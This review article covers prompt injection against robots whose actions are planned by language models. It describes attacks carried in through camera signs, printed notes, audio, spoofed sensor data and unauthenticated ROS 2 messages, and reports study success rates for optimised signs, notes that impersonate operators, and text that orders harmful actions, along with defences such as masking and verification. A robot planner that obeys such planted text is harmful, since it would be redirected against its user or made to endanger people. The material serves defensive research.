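# Prompt injection through environmental feedback in robots planned by language models

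## How a language-model planner uses feedback, and why feedback can carry commands

Prompt injection through environmental feedback is an attack on robots that use a large language model (LLM) to decide what to do next. An LLM takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. In these robots, the prompt contains the user's task and a description of the situation, and the continuation is the robot's next action or a list of actions. The model in this role is called the planner. Some robots use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. A separate controller carries out the planner's actions. For example, when the planner produces "pick up the apple", the controller moves the arm using its own grasping skill.

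The description of the situation comes from cameras, microphones, range sensors and the robot's own error reports. Software adds their output, called feedback, to the prompt while the robot works. Someone who can influence what the sensors pick up or what the error reports contain can therefore influence the prompt, and through it the robot's movements, without logging in to the robot or talking to its user.

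### Planning once and planning in a loop

The simplest LLM planner works in an open loop. It receives the task, perhaps with a list of visible objects, and writes the whole sequence of steps, and then the robot carries them out. If the gripper drops a block at step two, the robot still goes on to step three with nothing in its gripper. In a closed loop, the software calls the planner again after each action with updated feedback, so the planner can change the remaining steps.

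*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) set out the form of the closed loop that later researchers compared their planners with. The language model needs no further training. As the robot works, software appends short pieces of text to the prompt, and the model continues from there. The paper sorts these pieces into three kinds.

- **Success detection** is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the last skill worked.
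- **Passive scene description** arrives without the planner asking for it, usually as a list of the objects in view.
- **Active scene description** is the answer to a question that the planner itself has produced, for instance what food is on the counter. In the experiments a person answered, though a model that answers questions about images could do the same job.

Designers give planners feedback because it helps robots succeed more often. On a real tabletop, a robot arm had to finish a stack of blocks and sort fruit from bottles, while the researchers added noise to its movements so that some actions would fail. A planner that received the object list only once, at the start, succeeded in 20% of runs. With a fresh object list and a success verdict after every action, it succeeded in 90%, and with only one of the two, in 40 to 45%. These are averages over ten runs, so the exact figures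 are unreliable. Feedback helped because, in the stacking task, the bottom block of a half-built tower was hidden from the camera at first, and a planner that got only one description could not plan for a block missing from it.

The second real-world test put a mobile robot in an office kitchen for 120 trials. The baseline was SayCan, an earlier system that weighs the LLM's suggestions against learned estimates of what the robot can do at that moment, but never informs the LLM how the last step went. It completed 30.8% of tasks. Success verdicts raised that to 48.7%, and an object list on top of them to 60.4%. Some of the largest differences appeared when the experimenters deliberately spoiled the robot's actions: SayCan then completed none of the drawer tasks, against 44.4% for the full loop. (The gain was not universal. In simulation, adding success verdicts made one block-sorting task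 slightly worse, and the planner sometimes ignored its feedback and proposed using objects that were not there.)

People still supplied part of the feedback in that kitchen. *Grounding LLMs For Robot Task Planning Using Closed-loop State Feedback* (Bhat, Kaypak and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, BrainBody-LLM, that gets its feedback without them. One language model writes a plan in ordinary language, and a second translates each step into a robot command. When a command fails, the software pastes the error message from the simulator or motion controller into a new prompt, together with the task, the original plan, the objects present and the permitted actions. The first model then has to explain the failure and write a new plan that starts from the failed step. On ten household tasks in a simulator, feedback raised the success rate with GPT-4 from 0.38 to 0.54. Results varied considerably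 between the five repetitions, but two other models also gained about ten percentage points each.

Nobody reviews those error messages before they reach the planner, and in some systems they contain advice. In *CoPAL*, Joublin, Ceravola and colleagues (2023) write each message as a string with three parts: what failed, why it failed, and a suggested fix. In their test, a robot bartender planned ten cocktails, and only 5.7% of plans were executable without replanning. Every plan became executable once the system combined rule-based repairs with LLM replanning based on what had failed and why. The researchers also enriched the feedback, partly by adding suggestions, and better feedback reduced the number of replanning rounds.

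Legitimate feedback already proposes actions, so a planner that ignored every proposal in its feedback would lose some of the loop's benefit. Huang and colleagues report that a planner also acted on human remarks. When a person changed the goal in the middle of a task and then changed it back, the planner switched both times. It also ended a task when told "please stop", although none of the examples in its prompt showed such a case. This is convenient for the robot's owner, but it also shows that a later line in the prompt could replace the goal set by the request at the top.

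### One prompt, three steps

The kitchen prompt in *Inner Monologue* contains sample runs for the model to imitate. One of them, slightly shortened here, shows how a prompt grows. The user asks for a piece of fruit.

At step 1, the prompt contains only the designer's text and the user's request. The planner continues it with "find an orange", and the robot goes to look. At step 2, the prompt also includes that line and a list of objects in the camera's view, an apple and a can of Red Bull. There is no orange, so the planner switches to "pick up the apple". The grasp fails. At step 3, the prompt also includes the second action and the feedback "success: no", and the planner orders the same grasp again.

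| Text in the prompt | Present from | Where it comes from | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to the robot and its kitchen; sample runs | Step 1 | Designer | Someone who can write to the stored prompt files |
| "bring me a fruit" | Step 1 | User | The user; someone who intercepts the request on its way to the planner |
| "find an orange" | Step 2 | The planner's own output | Nobody directly, if the software is intact; indirectly, anyone who influenced that choice |
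| "scene: apple, redbull" | Step 2 | Camera, through object recognition | Anyone who can put things in view; anyone who can replace the images or the resulting text |
| "pick up the apple" | Step 3 | The planner's own output | As for the earlier action; the object list already influenced this one |
| "success: no" | Step 3 | Execution report | Anyone who can alter the evidence behind the verdict, or the message that carries it |

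The first two rows make up the task side of the prompt. Designers often keep one field for the task and another for what the robot observes. Strangers can influence the rows that come from the camera and the execution report. Although the table lists these two separately, both depended on the camera in this kitchen, because the success verdict came from a classifier that compared images taken before and after the action. A person who could interfere with the camera's view could therefore in principle affect both rows. In robots of the BrainBody-LLM type, the verdict comes from the controller, so an attacker would have to interfere with it through software or the network.

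*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) maps the same flow for a more recent design, a ground robot whose nearby server consults an LLM in the cloud. A component called the prompt builder combines the task, the scene description, stored session state and the designer's policy text into one package, whatever they contain. In the paper's model, no component between the user interface and the robot independently checks whether the resulting plan is safe, so safety depends entirely on the LLM. The analysis is theoretical. It identifies where someone could alter the prompt but doesn't estimate how often that would work.

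False lines also appear without an attacker. In the main kitchen experiments, a person typed in the object list as a stand-in for a perfect recogniser. When Huang and colleagues tried two off-the-shelf recognition models on ten kitchen episodes, one missed 28% of the objects, and only about 40% of the other's detections were correct. A closed-loop planner has to cope with errors of this size, so a planted falsehood may not look unusual.

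### Why the model cannot reliably tell instruction from data

A person reading the fruit example can tell from the labels and brackets that the request is an order and the object list is information. The model processes those labels and brackets as more text. An LLM computes the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the tokens before it, and a bracket influences that computation but doesn't isolate the text inside it.

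Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. A database, for example, can receive a command by one route and user-supplied values by another, so that it never runs a value as a command. This is a well-known fix for SQL injection, and programmers who neglect it leave their software open to attack. The guidance *prompt injection is not sql injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two attacks is misleading, because current mitigations for prompt injection try to separate instructions from data inside a technology "that inherently does not distinguish between the two". In remarks reported in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency adds that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", so there may never be a complete fix.

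Developers have tried to make models distinguish information from commands. Newer chat models mark each stretch of text with a role, such as system, user or tool, and are trained to use tool output as information but not to follow orders in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how models represent these roles internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role marks and trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the mark. They then gave the model text that was written like a user's message but marked as tool output. In one model, the style of the text outweighed its mark, and the classifier assigned about 88% probability to "user" and 9% to "tool".

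In 1,000 attempts to make software agents leak data, attacks succeeded more often when this internal confusion was greater, from 2% of cases where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Current models do resist many injected commands. In another of their tests, plain commands hidden in a web page succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model but one, which complied in 26%. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to training on familiar attack patterns rather than a reliable grasp of where text came from, and they cite red-teaming work in which determined humans defeated models with near-perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, models should be least resistant to text that looks least like their training examples. Robot feedback may well be such text, though their experiments involved no robots. A design like the 2022 kitchen prompt also relies on brackets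 alone to show where text came from.

The NCSC guidance recommends treating the LLM as a "confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider can induce to use its authority on the outsider's behalf. A robot's planner has authority over motors and grippers.

### Indirect injection and its neighbours

Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They pointed out that applications had begun to add retrieved web pages, emails and documents to the prompt, so an attacker could leave instructions in one of these sources and wait for somebody else's assistant to retrieve it. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, which could read the page a user had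 open and followed instructions on it that the user could not see. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

Greshake and colleagues write about software, but their reasoning applies to robots with little change, with perception taking the place of retrieval. They distinguish passive delivery, where the attacker leaves text for the model to find, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it to the model. A label on a parcel is passive delivery, and a sentence spoken near a robot's microphone is active delivery.

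Three other attacks are easy to confuse with indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, or someone who has taken over the user's channel, and the text arrives in the task field. Jailbreaking gets a model to do something that its safety training would normally make it refuse. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, that a robot jailbreak must also produce commands the machine can execute, because harmful text alone does not move a robot. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker typically plants during training or in a component from an outside supplier. An otherwise meaningless object, such as a blue cube, then switches the planner to the attacker's behaviour. Indirect injection needs no planted trigger and works on an unmodified model.

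Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, since an attacker can try to jailbreak a robot through its feedback, but the difference matters for defence. Many injected instructions involve actions that safety training doesn't cover. An order to drive to one loading zone instead of another, for example, is harmless in itself and wrong only because the user never gave it, so a model that is very good at refusing harmful requests may still comply.

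### An instruction or a false fact

An attacker who can write to the observation field can insert either an instruction to the robot or a false statement about the world that contains no instruction. The second is called context poisoning. Dorzhiev (2026) makes this distinction in *RIPA*, a study of injection through a simulated robot's camera, microphone and laser range scanner, although he uses "prompt injection" as the broad term for both.

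In the fruit example, an instruction would be wording on a packet that tells the robot to take a different item to a different person. A false fact could be much smaller. If the object list omits the apple, the robot may give up or fetch something else. If the verdict is "no" when the apple is already in the gripper, the planner orders an unnecessary second grasp. If it is "yes" after a failed grasp, the robot sets off without the apple. With these false facts, the planner still works toward the user's original goal, but it uses bad information.

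A filter can search for instructions, because text that gives the robot orders is out of place in a list of objects. It can't find a false fact this way, because "no obstacle ahead" has the same wording whether or not it is true, and only a second source of evidence can settle the matter. Some text is hard to classify as either an instruction or a fact. Dorzhiev includes test labels that only claim a package has been moved to the other zone, which are worded as facts but meant to redirect the robot. Error messages that include a suggestion are also hard to classify, because they contain advice even when they are legitimate.

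### Three kinds of access

What an attacker can insert depends on what the attacker can reach, and the published threat models come down to roughly three positions.

**Placing things in the surroundings** takes the least equipment. The attacker can use a printed sign, a relabelled box, or a pattern that makes a recogniser misidentify objects, and can leave before the robot arrives. Dorzhiev assumes this adversary can only place, change or replace labels on objects.

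**Transmitting sound or signals** requires being within range while the robot is sensing. The simplest example is speech near a microphone. Nagaraja and colleagues also list false GPS signals, phantom points in a laser scanner's view, and sound at a motion sensor's resonant frequency, which falsifies its rotation readings. These signals generally give the robot false information, while speech can also give it commands.

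**Writing to the robot's network or middleware** gives an attacker the most control. Many robots run on ROS 2, middleware that passes messages between software components. Without its optional security features, ROS 2 does not authenticate senders, so a rogue program on the same network can publish range readings as though it were the sensor. Dorzhiev describes this unprotected set-up as the usual one. Where the planner runs in the cloud, an attacker on the connection can alter the robot's report on its way to the planner. Huang, V B and colleagues note in their survey that the same attacker can also change the commands sent back, but that bypasses the planner and is no longer injection.

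One objection to studying this third position is that someone who can publish false range readings on an open ROS 2 network can also publish motor commands, and so has no need to deceive a language model. Dorzhiev concedes this but answers that deception is harder to notice, because the commands are the ones the planner should issue for the situation described to it, the logs are consistent, and a monitor that accepts any movement endorsed by the planner allows them. That seems right for robots with such monitoring. If a robot has an open network and no monitoring, an attacker can send motor commands directly, so securing the middleware comes first.

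A few cases do not fit neatly into these groups. Nagaraja and colleagues also consider a person who installs hardware between a camera and the robot's computer, and an outside service, such as a map or weather provider, that returns doctored data. The person needs sustained physical access to the robot. The service, like the network attacker, writes to the planner's prompt from outside, and the cloud model may call it on its own, without the operator seeing the call.

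### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure all these attacks by the attack success rate, the fraction of trials in which the attacker's intended outcome occurs. They define that outcome separately for each study. For text and speech, Dorzhiev counts a run as a success when the robot drives towards zone B, the attacker's choice, instead of zone A, and counts runs with no movement command before the time limit as failures. Ye and colleagues counted an attack on a software agent as successful when the agent uploaded a private file. Researchers could also judge success from the text of the plan alone, without checking whether the robot moved, so equal rates from two studies may describe quite different events.

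The number of trials also matters. One of Dorzhiev's models followed a certain kind of injected text in 61 of 100 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 51 to 71%, even though he had set the model to its least random mode.

An attack that uses false facts can count as successful even when the planner behaves sensibly. If the attacker invents an obstacle and the robot stops, the trial is scored as a successful attack, but a careful planner should stop when its sensors report something in the way. Dorzhiev therefore interprets his range-scanner results as a measure of whether the planner checks one source of information against another before acting.

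## Written text in the robot's field of view

A written sign is probably the easiest way to put words into a planner's prompt. The words can reach the prompt in two ways, depending on how the robot processes its camera images.

On the first route, the robot's OCR software finds areas of the image that resemble writing and converts them to characters. The robot's software then pastes the resulting string into the observation field, next to the object list. The planner can then be a text-only model. It receives the words without their size, colour or position, unless the designer adds those details. Because the words are in a separate string, the designer can also filter them before they reach the planner.

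On the second route, a vision-language model receives the image itself. A part of the model called the vision encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers in the same internal format as the text tokens, and the language model computes its output from the two together. The model may pick up any legible writing as it interprets the scene, even if nobody asked it to read. The sign's wording never exists as a string that a filter could check, and the sign's colours, size and angle can all affect the result. (If several robots share their observations, one robot's reading of a sign can also reach planners whose cameras never saw it.)

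Four recent studies of written signs all tested the second route and offer only indirect evidence about the first. In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) inserted attack text into images of simulated rooms, and an OCR model extracted it in 91.4% of cases. A robot with OCR of that quality would have received most of those instructions as text. These experiments don't show whether a planner follows an instruction more or less often in that form.

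### How much wording and colour matter

A sign with an order on it often fails to change what a robot does. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents a street scene in which pedestrians are crossing and the correct decision is to stop. A driving system built on GPT-4o ignored a sign with a one-word order to go ahead, but went ahead when the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the word.

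They therefore automated the search for effective signs. Their attacker can place a sign in view but cannot touch the vehicle or its software. The attacker also knows the task and the planner's standing prompt, and can test images on the same model. In the first stage of the search, a second language model proposes short phrases and is told which ones worked. In the second, an optimiser tries combinations of phrases and colours to find one sign that works across many pictures of a scene, because a real attacker cannot know exactly which frame the robot will capture.

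The researchers tested the signs on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5 8B, a much smaller model with openly available weights, in three tasks. A drone had to choose between two rooftops for an emergency landing, one empty and one crowded. DriveLM, a driving system that queries a vision-language model with a chain of questions about its camera images, had to choose the car's next move. CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, had to find a particular police department's patrol car. The rates below are for images not used in the optimisation.

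| Task | Answer the attacker wanted | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | The crowded roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | An unsafe move, such as driving on | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking (CloudTrack) | A civilian car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer in 51% of the driving trials with a sign and in a third of those without one, so the sign accounts for only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never gave the attacker's answer without a sign. The signs also transferred to new images better with GPT-4o than with InternVL. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better text recognition, which lets it read a sign even when the design isn't ideal for the image.

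On the images used to design the signs, GPT-4o's rates were almost the same, at 72.75% for landing, 81.78% for driving and 92.0% for tracking. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives different figures for landing (68.1%) and tracking (95.5%). The introduction to the CHAI paper also gives 95.5% for tracking, but the paper's results table lists 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL.

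The landing task was also tested in closed loop in a flight simulator, where the drone approached two adjacent roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs, even though its altitude and viewing angle kept changing. Fresh images during the approach failed to correct the error in those runs. The Decoder describes the 92% as a jump from the single-image rate, but the single-image scene had people on the bad roof instead of debris, so the comparison can't show that repeated planning makes a drone easier to mislead.

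Burbano and colleagues switched off one stage of the search at a time to separate the effects of wording and appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 6.3% of trials with optimised colours and a poorly chosen phrase, 25.5% with well-chosen phrases in plain colours, and 72.75% with the full method. In the tracking task, wording accounted for nearly all of the success. The rate was 0% with a poor phrase, 86.5% with good phrases in plain colours, and 92% with both optimised. Skipping the colour search may therefore reduce an attacker's success rate greatly or only slightly, depending on the task.

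The researchers also tried an older kind of attack, a printed pattern that means nothing to a person but is computed to mislead a model. It worked poorly against a third model, LLaVA, even though they had full access to the model's internals when they computed the pattern. A pattern covering 5.5% of the landing image succeeded in 10% of trials, and one covering 64% succeeded in 40%. No attacker could plausibly cover two thirds of a drone's view, while a few legible words take up much less space.

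The physical test used a small robotic car. A second vehicle blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers printed a sign intended to make the model order the car forward. GPT-4o gave that order in 87.8% of trials when the sign was on the blocking vehicle, 92.5% when it stood to one side, and 4.3% when there was no sign. InternVL's rates in the same three conditions were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%. The researchers varied the lighting and positions, but they scored the models' responses to photographs taken with the car's camera, so these rates measure commands to drive on, not collisions. In one answer, GPT-4o listed the vehicle ahead, mentioned the risk of hitting it, and then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

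Some of these signs contain no instructions. The rooftop sign in the flight simulator claimed that the roof was safe, and the civilian car in the tracking attack had the police department's name on it. Both are context poisoning, which a filter that looks for instructions would miss.

### Notes that compete with a clear command

In the landing and tracking tasks, the user had left a judgement to the model, and the sign contained an answer. A sorting robot with a clear command has less room for interpretation. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with ordinary, unoptimised printed notes.

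The photographs showed a real table from above, with plastic fruit and vegetables, a blue basket for fruit, a green one for vegetables and a red one for everything else. A paper note always lay in the same place, just below the baskets. The model received a photograph and a command, and had to return the item to pick up, the basket to put it in, the steps, and a short explanation. No robot arm moved. An attack succeeded if the model chose the item and basket that the note was meant to make it choose.

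The 20 notes fell into four categories of five:

- **Signage** looked like an ordinary workplace label, for example one that marks a basket as a collection point.
- **Task redefinition** proposed a different sorting rule.
- **Authority impersonation** was worded as a message from the control system, an operator or a safety procedure.
- **Conflict** contradicted the command directly, for instance by forbidding the correct basket.

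The researchers combined the notes with three commands. The first told the robot to put a fruit in the blue basket. The second named a banana as well as the basket. The third gave the full rule for all three baskets and told the robot to begin with a fruit. They tested each combination of note and command with three table arrangements and three models, running ten trials for each setup. Of the 5,670 trials, 5,400 were attacks and the rest used a harmless control note ("Have a nice day!").

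Overall, the attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. The control note never caused the kind of error the attacks aimed for, so the attacks worked because of the notes' wording, not because there was paper on the table. The arrangement of the table made little difference. Each cell below gives the figures for GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen, in that order.

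| Kind of note | Basket named | Item and basket named | Full sorting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signage | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| Task redefinition | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 20.0 / 38.0 / 6.0% |
| Authority impersonation | 56.7 / 62.7 / 13.3% | 80.0 / 67.3 / 6.0% | 80.0 / 80.0 / 12.7% |
| Conflict | 20.0 / 22.7 / 7.3% | 40.0 / 35.3 / 5.3% | 27.3 / 46.7 / 9.3% |
| All notes | 19.2 / 21.3 / 5.2% | 30.0 / 25.7 / 2.8% | 31.8 / 41.2 / 7.0% |

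Labels failed completely here, although they had misled the drones in the CHAI tests. This is probably because the sorting command already specified the blue basket, and a label calling a basket a collection point doesn't contradict that order. The drones had to decide for themselves whether a roof was safe, so a label calling it safe bore directly on their decision.

More surprisingly, GPT-4o and Gemini were most vulnerable when the command stated the full sorting rule, although more complete instructions might be expected to make a planner harder to mislead. Samarakoon and colleagues explain that a stated rule gives the note something to overwrite. The model has to work out the basket from the rule, so if the note substitutes another rule, the wrong basket follows logically. When the command simply names the blue basket, a note with a new rule for fruit has no rule to replace, and the model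 still chooses the blue basket.

This explanation fits the second row of the table well, where success went from zero to between 6% and 38%, but it doesn't account for all the results. Gemini's overall rate rose by about 20 percentage points between the first command and the third, and the rule-changing notes contributed roughly half of that. For GPT-4o, naming the banana in the command without stating a rule had already raised the rate from 19.2% to 30.0%.

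Success rates varied even more between individual notes than between categories. A note presented as an operator's override succeeded in 80% of trials averaged over the three models, and one that forbade the correct basket succeeded in 67%. A note that told the robot to pick up a carrot instead worked every time on Gemini under the first two commands and never on GPT-4o or Qwen, so an attacker cannot assume that a note that works on one model will work on another.

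Some of the successful injections may also not have been mistakes by the planner. One note in the authority group, which claimed that the blue basket was out of service, succeeded in 89% of GPT-4o's trials and 82% of Gemini's. A human worker who found such a note might well use another basket or ask someone. The planner had no second source to check the claim against, and the required answer format let it choose among three baskets but not stop and ask.

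### What the models wrote about the notes

In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. In a typical case, Gemini stated the original task and then cited the operator's override as its reason for departing from it. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models knowingly deferred to the notes, and that a defence must therefore change how much weight a model gives to text in the scene.

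The practical conclusion seems right, but "knowingly" overstates the evidence. The researchers identified mentions by searching for keywords, and the answer format put the explanation after the item, the basket and the steps, so the explanation may only justify a basket the model had already chosen. For someone operating such a robot, it is more useful to know that a log of the planner's explanations would have contained traces of nearly all these attacks.

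When attacks failed, Gemini's explanations explicitly rejected the note in 29.6% of cases, compared with 20.2% for Qwen and 11.2% for GPT-4o. Most of the other explanations didn't mention the note. The researchers argue that Qwen's attack success rate is low because it attends less to text in the scene, and that a more conspicuous note might succeed. They add that Qwen complied whenever it mentioned a note.

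The paper's own figures conflict with that last claim. If Qwen explicitly rejected the note in about a fifth of its roughly 1,700 failed attacks, it did so some 345 times, while only 90 attacks succeeded. By the same calculation, among cases where a model either followed or openly rejected a note, Qwen complied in about one in five, Gemini in nearly three in five, and GPT-4o in about three in four. Qwen mentioned the notes less often than the other two, but it seems to have rejected them more often when it did mention them. A more conspicuous note might still work on Qwen, but these results support that prediction less strongly than the paper suggests.

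### Orders to do harm

Li and colleagues studied text that orders a robot to do something harmful, such as injuring a person or animal, breaking objects, damaging itself or invading someone's privacy. Unlike putting a banana in the wrong basket, these are actions a model learns to refuse in safety training. The researchers call the attack an indirect environmental jailbreak because the order comes from the surroundings and is meant to get past the model's refusals.

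One benchmark has 544 scenes from simulated kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms, with 3,957 harmful instructions. Software overlaid text on the robot's camera frames, as if someone had written or projected it there. A language model drafted this text as short instructions and revised it over up to ten rounds. Meanwhile, a vision-language model from the Qwen family stood in for the target, and an evaluator scored the results. GPT-4o then judged whether each final attack had produced harmful behaviour.

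Attacks succeeded in 75% of cases against Qwen3-VL-Plus, 59% against GPT-4o and 56% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Success rates were lower against DeepSeek-VL2 (32%), GLM-4.5 (30%) and Claude 3.5 (21%). The researchers suggest that GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-VL2 planned too poorly to complete the harmful task, which may partly explain the lower rates for those two models.

Li and colleagues found that harmful instructions succeeded more often against Qwen3-VL-Plus when they appeared as text in the scene than when they were given as direct input. Unmodified instructions succeeded 29% of the time as direct input and 57% of the time in the scene. For optimised text, the rates were 46% and 75%. This suggests that the model's safety training covered typed requests better than writing in an image, although they did not test that explanation.

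Text in the scene can also stop a robot from doing its work. A second experiment used text meant to make the planner abandon the benchmark's 1,632 ordinary household tasks. The share of tasks planned successfully fell from 60% to 14% for Qwen3-VL-Plus and from 53% to 13% for GPT-4o. The paper reports the GPT-4o drop as 56.6%, but its own rates give a relative drop of about 75%. The other four models planned at most a quarter of the tasks correctly even without an attack, so their smaller drops are weak evidence of resistance.

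### What the camera can read

The overlaid text in those rooms was usually clear. A moving robot may see a sign from far away, at an angle or blurred. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, measured how much these conditions matter, using ten models in two simulators and six on a real ground vehicle.

The attacker in this study knows less than the one in the CHAI study. This attacker doesn't know what the user has asked for and cannot test signs on the target, but does know the name the model goes by. In a small preliminary experiment, four chat models had to count traffic lights in a picture that also contained an order to give a different answer. Two of the four followed the order when it named nobody. None followed it when it was addressed to a different name, and all four did when it used the name the researchers had assigned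 to them. A language model then drafted many such orders, and the researchers chose the ones that another model could read most reliably.

In simulation, the signs succeeded more than 70% of the time in most combinations of model and task. Across question answering, planning and navigation, their success rates were 88% to 98% against GPT-4o and 16% to 35% against Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. On the real vehicle, which sent its images to a server and received navigation commands back, the rates ranged from 80% against a Llama model to 98% against two Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

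Those results are for a legible sign. Attacks succeeded 81% to 99% of the time at one metre, depending on the model, and 5% to 36% at five metres. Turning the sign 45 degrees away from the camera reduced success to between 53% and 82%, and turning it 60 degrees reduced it to between 3% and 31%. Ling and colleagues describe the attack as highly robust to viewing angle, which is true up to about 20 degrees but hard to reconcile with the figures at 60. Blur from driving over uneven grass also reduced success, to between 25% and 55%. Darkness had much less effect, with success rates of 55% to 97% at night.

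Distance protects a moving robot less than these numbers suggest. If the sign stands beside the robot's route, the writing grows larger in the image as the robot approaches. A closed-loop planner receives a new image at every step, and an attacker may need only one in which the writing is legible. A fixed camera over a workbench does not move closer to the writing, but the writing may be legible from the start, as it was in the fruit-sorting test.

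The models complied less often when the text was in Chinese, French or Spanish instead of English. Compliance fell from 95% of trials to between 87% and 88% for GPT-4o, from 98% to around 20% for GPT-4 Turbo, and from 92% to between 12% and 18% for the Llama model. Burbano and colleagues had also found that GPT-4o followed signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which people nearby might not understand.

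### Why the rates differ so much

All four studies tested GPT-4o, so its results show how much depends on the test.

| Study | How the researchers arrived at the text | What counted as success | GPT-4o's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | Optimised on the target model | The answer matches the one the attacker wanted | 71–92% on images, by task |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | 20 fixed notes, averaged | The item and basket match the note's aim | 27.0% |
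| Li and colleagues | Optimised on a different model | GPT-4o judges that the plan is harmful | 59% |
| Ling and colleagues | Chosen for legibility, with the model's name | A target word appears in the output | 88–98% in simulation, 95% on the vehicle |

Most of the gap between the first two studies probably comes from how the text was selected. The 27.0% average includes five labels that never worked and five rule changes that worked only under one command, which an attacker would not use. Authority notes alone reached 57% to 80% on GPT-4o, not far from the optimised signs.

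The results also depend on how each study defined success. Ling and colleagues looked for a single word in the output, so they would also count an answer that mentioned the word but declined to act on it. Samarakoon and colleagues required the choice of a particular basket and, for some notes, a particular item. In the jailbreak study, GPT-4o judged its own plans as well as those of the other models.

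The studies also differ in whether the user had given an instruction. Every paper note appeared alongside an explicit user command, and some notes directly contradicted it. Li and colleagues define their jailbreak as a case where the user has given no instruction, so the text on the wall has no user's task to override. This may help to explain why the Qwen family's rate was 5% in the paper-note study and 75% in the jailbreak study. However, the models were not identical, and the attack text in the jailbreak study had been tuned on a Qwen model, which would also have raised the rate.

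These results do not give a single figure for how vulnerable robots are to signs. The models also predate the leading systems of late 2026, and newer models could be more or less vulnerable.

### Warnings, verification and masking

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences on the same notes, commands and table layouts.

**A warning in the prompt** told the model to ignore any instructions in printed text that might appear in the workspace. **Two-stage verification** sent the finished plan, the image and the original command to the same model in a fresh call to check whether the plan followed the command, and the call returned a corrected plan if it didn't. **Text masking** used OCR to find writing in the image and covered it with a plain colour before the planner received the image.

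| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Two-stage verification | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Text masking | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The warning takes almost no effort to add and nearly eliminated successful attacks on Gemini, but it reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o only to a quarter of its original value. When the command stated the full sorting rule, GPT-4o followed two notes in every trial despite the warning: one saying the blue basket was out of service and one forbidding its use. These two notes account for about half of its remaining failures. The first is worded as a fact, so a warning about instructions may not cover it.

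Verification did better on GPT-4o and worse on Gemini. The second call sees the same photograph, including the note, so a note that misled the model once can do so again. The remaining failures came mainly from notes that appealed to authority or safety. Verification also adds a second model call for every plan, so a robot in a closed loop would need an extra call at each step.

Masking stopped all 5,400 attacks. Masked words never reach the planner, so the defence doesn't depend on the planner's judgement, but the OCR software has to find all the text that the planner could read. The attacks used printed notes in one place, photographed from directly above. Handwriting or lettering at a steep angle would be a harder test. Samarakoon and colleagues leave attacks optimised against such defences to future work.

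All three defences left the model's performance on the control trials unchanged. This is reassuring only for robots that do similar work, since sorting plastic fruit into coloured baskets requires no reading. A warehouse robot looking for a shelf number, a kitchen robot choosing between two similar packets and a care robot handling medicine all need the text that masking removes. Masking could create a new hazard for the care robot, because two medicines may differ only in what is printed on the box.

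Ling and colleagues compared strict and loose versions of masking and the prompt warning. Strict masking covered all the text the software detected, while loose masking covered only text containing listed keywords. The strict warning told the model to ignore all text in its surroundings, while the loose warning applied only to text that was irrelevant or potentially harmful. Every version reduced the attacks, and strict masking reduced them most. The loose versions consistently let more attacks through than the strict ones. Keyword lists missed attacks because the orders could be worded without any obviously malicious term.

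General-purpose safety tools gave only partial protection against harmful orders. Li and colleagues tested their attack against Qwen3Guard, a model that screens content for harm, and another defence called SAP. Qwen3Guard cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 52%, and SAP cut it to 65%. Both did considerably better against the unoptimised text, where Qwen3Guard cut the success rate from 57% to 18% and SAP cut it to 37%. A harm screen would presumably do little about the fruit-sorting notes, since nothing in them is harmful.

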